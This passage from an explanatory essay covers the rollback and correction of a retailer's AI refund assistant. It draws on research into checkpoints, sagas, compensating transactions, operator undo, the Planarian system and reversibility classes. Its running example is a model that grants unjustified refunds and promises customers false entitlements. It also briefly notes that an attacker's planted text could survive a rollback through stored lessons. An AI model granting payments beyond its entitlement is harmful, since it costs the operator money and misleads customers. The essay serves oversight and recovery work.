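*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* deals with this by limiting what the agent may keep. The agent's memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. It does not describe the current state, which must come from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback undid, the agent should treat the observation as history and check it again.

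Across three benchmarks, this method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. The paper also proves that the best policy under its method does at least as well as the best policy under more restricted methods, because its method allows more options. The proof doesn't show that an agent will find that policy.

Keeping a lesson helps when the agent was working properly and made a mistake that tests can detect. It can defeat the purpose of reverting when the operator no longer trusts whatever wrote the lesson. On Friday, model B might sum up its week by noting that customers complain less when they get refunds immediately. This could be accurate, but it would encourage model A to repeat B's fault. A lesson could also carry over text that an attacker planted in the discarded work, even after the operator has rebuilt the cache.

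The retailer can still learn from B's week, but someone other than B should record the lesson. The supervisor could turn the false entitlements she found into test cases and require every later model to refuse those refunds. The lesson would then affect which model the retailer releases, but it wouldn't enter the assistant's memory.

### A tested recovery package

*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works and found that rollback is rare. The survey describes this collection as a map of the field, not a complete count. It found that researchers pay more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve information than to how operators can correct or recover it. An operator that wants to restore several stores together will therefore probably have to build much of the procedure itself.

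Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests what such a procedure should include. Before an operator adopts a change, it should prepare a recovery package and test it. The package may contain:

- the previous configuration, which in Lonkar's definition includes the model, prompt, memory, tools, control program and rules
- information about which memory formats each version can read
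- the versions of tools and of the interfaces to other services
- feature flags and the settings that route requests
- any migration steps needed to restore service

If the change affects the agent's memory, the operator also needs a snapshot or a reversible migration. Lonkar adds that the operator should identify irreversible actions before enabling them. The list omits the server's cache, which Zhang and Yang's results suggest adding, and the optimizer state needed to continue training.

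Lonkar has not tested the package on a real agent. The paper's only experiment simulates its statistical rule for accepting changes, which provides no evidence about recovery. The case for the package is based on experience with other software, including GitHub's. GitHub tested its backup procedure at least daily, so it knew roughly how long a restore would take. But it had never needed to rebuild an entire database cluster from a backup, and during the outage its public estimates of the repair time were too short.

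Before introducing model B, the retailer could rehearse a full rollback to model A. It would disconnect the refund tool in a copy of the system, let B handle a day of invented conversations, restore every part, and copy the day's refunds from the test ledger into the restored notes. It would then test A with simulated customers who ask for a refund they have already received. If A approves a second refund, the retailer has found a mismatch before paying out any money.

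## Effects outside the system and compensating actions

By Friday, customers have B's refunds in their bank accounts and have read its messages. Restoring the assistant changes neither. Premise 6 requires the retailer to undo such effects or compensate for them. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1980s, initially to deal with computer crashes.

### Holding output back

After a crash, engineers can restore a system's programs to consistent checkpoints, but they can't roll back an outside party such as a bank. If a payment program returns to a checkpoint from before a transfer, its records no longer match the bank's. Before a system sends output to a recipient that can't be rolled back, it must therefore ensure that it can always recover the state that produced the output. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

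Strom and Yemini addressed this problem in 1985 with a method called optimistic recovery. Programs inside the system act on each other's messages before the system has saved them to disk, and the system tracks which results depend on which messages. If a crash destroys an unsaved message, every program that relied on it rolls back to an earlier state. According to *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a patent on the method, a message to the outside world may leave only when every message that led to it is in storage that survives a crash.

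That wait is usually short, but it guarantees only that the system can account for a payment, not that the payment is correct. Model B's unjustified refunds would have met the rule, since the system could have logged every message behind them. To guard against B's fault, the retailer would have to hold refunds long enough for somebody to notice it.

With a 24-hour hold, the supervisor could have stopped everything B approved since Thursday afternoon, but the earlier refunds would already have gone out. A five-day hold would have caught all the refunds, but customers with genuine claims would have waited five days longer for their money. In a live chat, the assistant can't delay its replies.

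### Sagas

An operator can instead let the effect happen and act to correct for it if it turns out to be wrong. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed this for long database transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A long one ties up records that shorter transactions need, so the paper suggested splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete every step or run compensating transactions to correct for the completed ones.

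Developers now use sagas for tasks that involve several services. As The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* explains, a single database transaction can't cover services that each have their own database. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* gives the example of a travel site that books a trip through several other services. Its saga might look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
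|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a car | Cancel the car |
| 2 | Book a hotel room | Cancel the room and pay any fee |
| 3 | Buy a flight | Return the ticket, if the fare permits it |

If the flight has sold out, the site cancels the room and then the car. It cancels in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, if the hotel gave a discount to customers with a rental car, cancelling the car first might void the discount and raise the hotel's fee.

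The order of the steps also matters. A flight ticket is often the hardest to return, so the site buys it last, when no later step can fail and force a return.

### Why compensation is not undo

While the site held the hotel room, another traveller may have found the hotel full and booked elsewhere, and the hotel doesn't get her booking back when the site cancels the room.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe a customer who returns goods to a shop. Her purchase may already have led the shop to order more stock and add her to its mailing list. A strict undo would also reverse those actions and whatever depended on them, much like the domino effect among checkpoints. Compensation can leave them in place while bringing the shop to an acceptable state. The shop's policy determines whether she gets money or store credit,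 and whether the order to the supplier stands. The shop may end up in a different state than if she had never bought anything. Once it starts compensating, it has to finish, because a partly cancelled sale would not leave it in an acceptable state.

To judge a compensation, Korth and colleagues compare the result with a hypothetical history in which the dependent actions took place without the original one. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Let T be a mistake, D what others did afterwards, and C an action that exactly cancels T when it follows directly. If T and D commute, then

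T, D, C = D, T, C = D,

and the mistake leaves no trace. In the store-credit example, the mistaken €40 commutes with a €30 purchase, provided that the customer can afford the purchase either way. It doesn't commute with a 10% bonus on balances above €80, which is why the reversing entry left her €9 too much.

Correcting a mistake often doesn't undo people's reactions to it either. If B promises a customer a refund on Tuesday, she may spend the money on Wednesday, and correcting the promise on Friday won't undo her purchase.

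### An e-mail store that operators can rewind

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a system that restores a whole e-mail server to an earlier state and also deals with what its users have already seen. If an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly on Monday and discovers on Thursday that it has been discarding good mail, the operator can correct the problem in three steps, which Brown and Patterson call rewind, repair and replay.

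To rewind, the operator restores everything on the server's disks, including the operating system, to its state before the mistake. She then repairs the filter, or changes anything else she likes. Finally, the system replays on the repaired server every delivery and user action since that point, so the good mail now gets through.

Replay is possible because a proxy, a program between the users and the mail server, logs each request before the server handles it. The log records what the user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, because the faulty server may have carried out the request wrongly. The proxy also gives each message a permanent identifier, since the server's own message numbers change whenever a folder changes.

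However, replay can change mail that a user has already read. For example, if the corrected filter blocks a message she has read, the message vanishes from her mailbox. The system therefore logs a hash of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. It ignores messages that appear only after the replay. If a message she saw is missing or different, the system adds an apology to her mailbox with an explanation of what changed and why.

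A user may also have acted on what she read. If she deleted a message and the replay changes its text, her reason for deleting it may no longer hold. The system then typically cancels the deletion, tells her, and lets her decide whether to delete the message again.

Brown and Patterson combine delay with explanation for mail that the server rejects. The sender immediately gets a notice that delivery has failed but the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator corrects the settings within that time, the mail arrives. Once the final rejection is sent, replay no longer delivers the message, because nobody knows what the sender did in response. The retailer could similarly acknowledge a refund claim at once and confirm the refund a day later.

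Brown and Patterson measured the cost with a simulated load of 10,000 users:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added time for an empty delivery session | 62 milliseconds |
| Added time for a median mail-reading session | 484 milliseconds |
| Log for 1,000 users | About 0.45 gigabytes a day |
| Rewinding to a point 30 minutes earlier | 9 minutes 50 seconds |
| Replay speed | 1.3 times the original peak traffic |

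The delays are small, particularly since they are spread over a whole session. The log figure is an estimate that excludes the effect of a programming error, which more than doubled the log's size in the test. On that estimate, one 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of activity for all 10,000 users. Replay is the main weakness, because five days of traffic at the peak rate would take nearly four days to replay. Ordinary traffic is lighter, though, and Brown and Patterson thought they could speed up the process considerably.

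They had not yet tested the system with human operators. They expected users to accept changes to their mail if someone explained the changes, because users already accepted virus filters' notices that a message had been removed. They did not try to recall mail already sent to other servers. The retailer's problem is mostly like that of the sent mail, since B's messages and refunds have already gone out.

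### Planarian

In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine snapshots and compensating actions for AI agents. Their program, Planarian, runs the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and running programs it can save and restore. The agent's requests to outside services go through a proxy, which prepares a way to reverse each request before passing it on and rejects any request it can't make reversible.

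The prototype handles changes to databases. Suppose an agent raises the price of every shoe by 10%. Cutting the prices by 10% afterwards would turn an original €100 into €99, so the proxy needs the old values. It adds two steps to the agent's request, and the database carries out all three as one transaction:

1. Copy the rows that the change will affect.
2. Make the change.
3. Record which rows it affected.

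To return to an earlier state, Planarian works through its log of requests in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting any rows the agent added. It then restores the sandbox. It takes snapshots only between tool calls, to keep the database and sandbox consistent. It leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds to it a description of the restored state and of what happened after earlier attempts from that point.

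Guo and colleagues report a large benefit in one game and low costs elsewhere:

| Test | Result compared with no state management |
|---|---|
| Mario | 15 times the score |
| Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft | 1.4 times the score in each |
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% more time |
| 16 tasks in building and configuring software | Less than 3% more time |
| 50 database tasks | 3% more time |

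The game results aren't evidence for compensating actions because the games involved no outside service. Taking snapshots can change a game's timing, which may account for some of the gain. An agent with snapshots but no rollback did better than one with neither, though not as well as one with the full system. The database tasks did use compensating actions, but the researchers replayed recorded requests and measured time, so the 3% figure is little evidence of how useful a rollback would be after a real mistake.

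Planarian also assumes that nobody else is using the same data. If a colleague sets one pair of shoes to €80 after the agent's price rise, writing the old value back erases her change. Under this assumption, reversing a request is close to a true undo and avoids the difficulties that Korth and colleagues describe, but those difficulties remain when customers and banks are involved. The prototype would block a bank transfer, so a retailer's assistant couldn't pay refunds unless the prototype were changed.

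### Five classes of reversibility

An operator could instead decide in advance how freely an agent may take each kind of action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify somebody |
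| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if a complete copy of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition.

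Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use and judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the others were stricter. One source of disagreement was whether to assume that an outsider had seen the change. The proportions are therefore uncertain, but if Sufi's stricter ratings are right, even fewer actions are restorable.

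In one recovery experiment, an agent edited a file, somebody else then edited it too, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A program that merged the two versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file for a person to sort out when both edits were on the same line. In a test with Git, a program that stores successive versions of code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later version from the history and left the agent's mistake in it. After any recovery, the retailer should therefore check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

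The right class can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. For example, when the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Requiring approval can also interrupt agents often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

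### Requests that change after a restore

A restored system may send a request it has already sent. Ordinary programs handle this by attaching an identifier to each request. If a payment program crashes and restarts, it resends the request with the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the duplicate and ignore it.

This safeguard works only if the program repeats its request exactly. After a restore, a language model writes the request again and may choose a different identifier or different wording. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rounding differences in the processors can cause this even at the setting that should make the model's output most predictable. In the paper's test, which used simulated services and one model, all 10 restores led to a duplicate action, while 10 runs without a restore produced none.

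Replaying the model's recorded answers would avoid the difference, but only while the replay follows the original run. For refunds, a simpler remedy is to have ordinary code, not the model, build the identifier from the order number and the item. If model A then requests a second refund on the same item, the payment program finds the identifier in its ledger and rejects the request, even if the wording is different or A requests €38 where B paid €40. This works only if the retailer does not restore the ledger to an earlier state along with the assistant.

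### The retailer's refunds and messages

The classes would apply to the retailer's assistant roughly as follows.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | R0 | It changes nothing |
| Writing a note | R1, until somebody acts on it | The retailer can restore the earlier notes |
| Approving a refund that is still in a queue | R1, if the customer doesn't know yet | The retailer can remove it from the queue |
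| Charging a customer too much | R2 | The retailer can pay the money back |
| Paying an unjustified refund | R3 | The retailer needs the customer to return the money |
| Telling a customer that she is entitled to a refund | R4 | She has read it |

The retailer can correct an overcharge by itself with a refund, which is the usual compensating action for a sale. Here the retailer overpaid through the refund itself, so it cannot correct the error alone.

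The last row causes a practical problem because Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, which covers every answer the assistant gives. If a person had to approve each one, the assistant would be of little use. The retailer would have to authorise ordinary answers in general and have a person approve only messages that promise money or cancel an order. Waghmare and Sufi also stress that reversibility is separate from severity. The customer can't unread a wrong delivery date, but it may do her little harm.

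For refunds, a daily limit may be more useful than approving each payment. If the assistant can pay up to €1,000 a day without asking, faulty refunds that go unnoticed for five days cost at most €5,000. The limit would also stop genuine refunds on a busy day, so somebody has to be available to raise it.

The retailer should work out which refunds to correct before it restores Sunday's memory, because restoring it removes B's notes from use. *Always-On Agents* holds that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored records that authorised them, and B's notes are such records. If the retailer keeps no copy of the notes, it will still have a list of payments but may not know why B made each one.

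It then has to decide which customers to ask for the money. If a refund was a euros, the chance of getting it back is q, and each request costs c euros in staff time and lost goodwill, asking is worthwhile only if

q × a > c.

If each request costs €15 and has a 30% chance of success, asking for €40 back recovers €12 on average, which is less than the request costs, while asking for €400 recovers €120. The retailer would probably write off most of B's refunds and pursue a few large ones.

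Contacting customers who have been promised money but not yet paid is more urgent, because they may still spend what they expect to receive. The retailer can honour the promise or withdraw it. A withdrawal message should say what the assistant told the customer, why that was wrong, and whom to contact if the customer has already bought something because of the promise.
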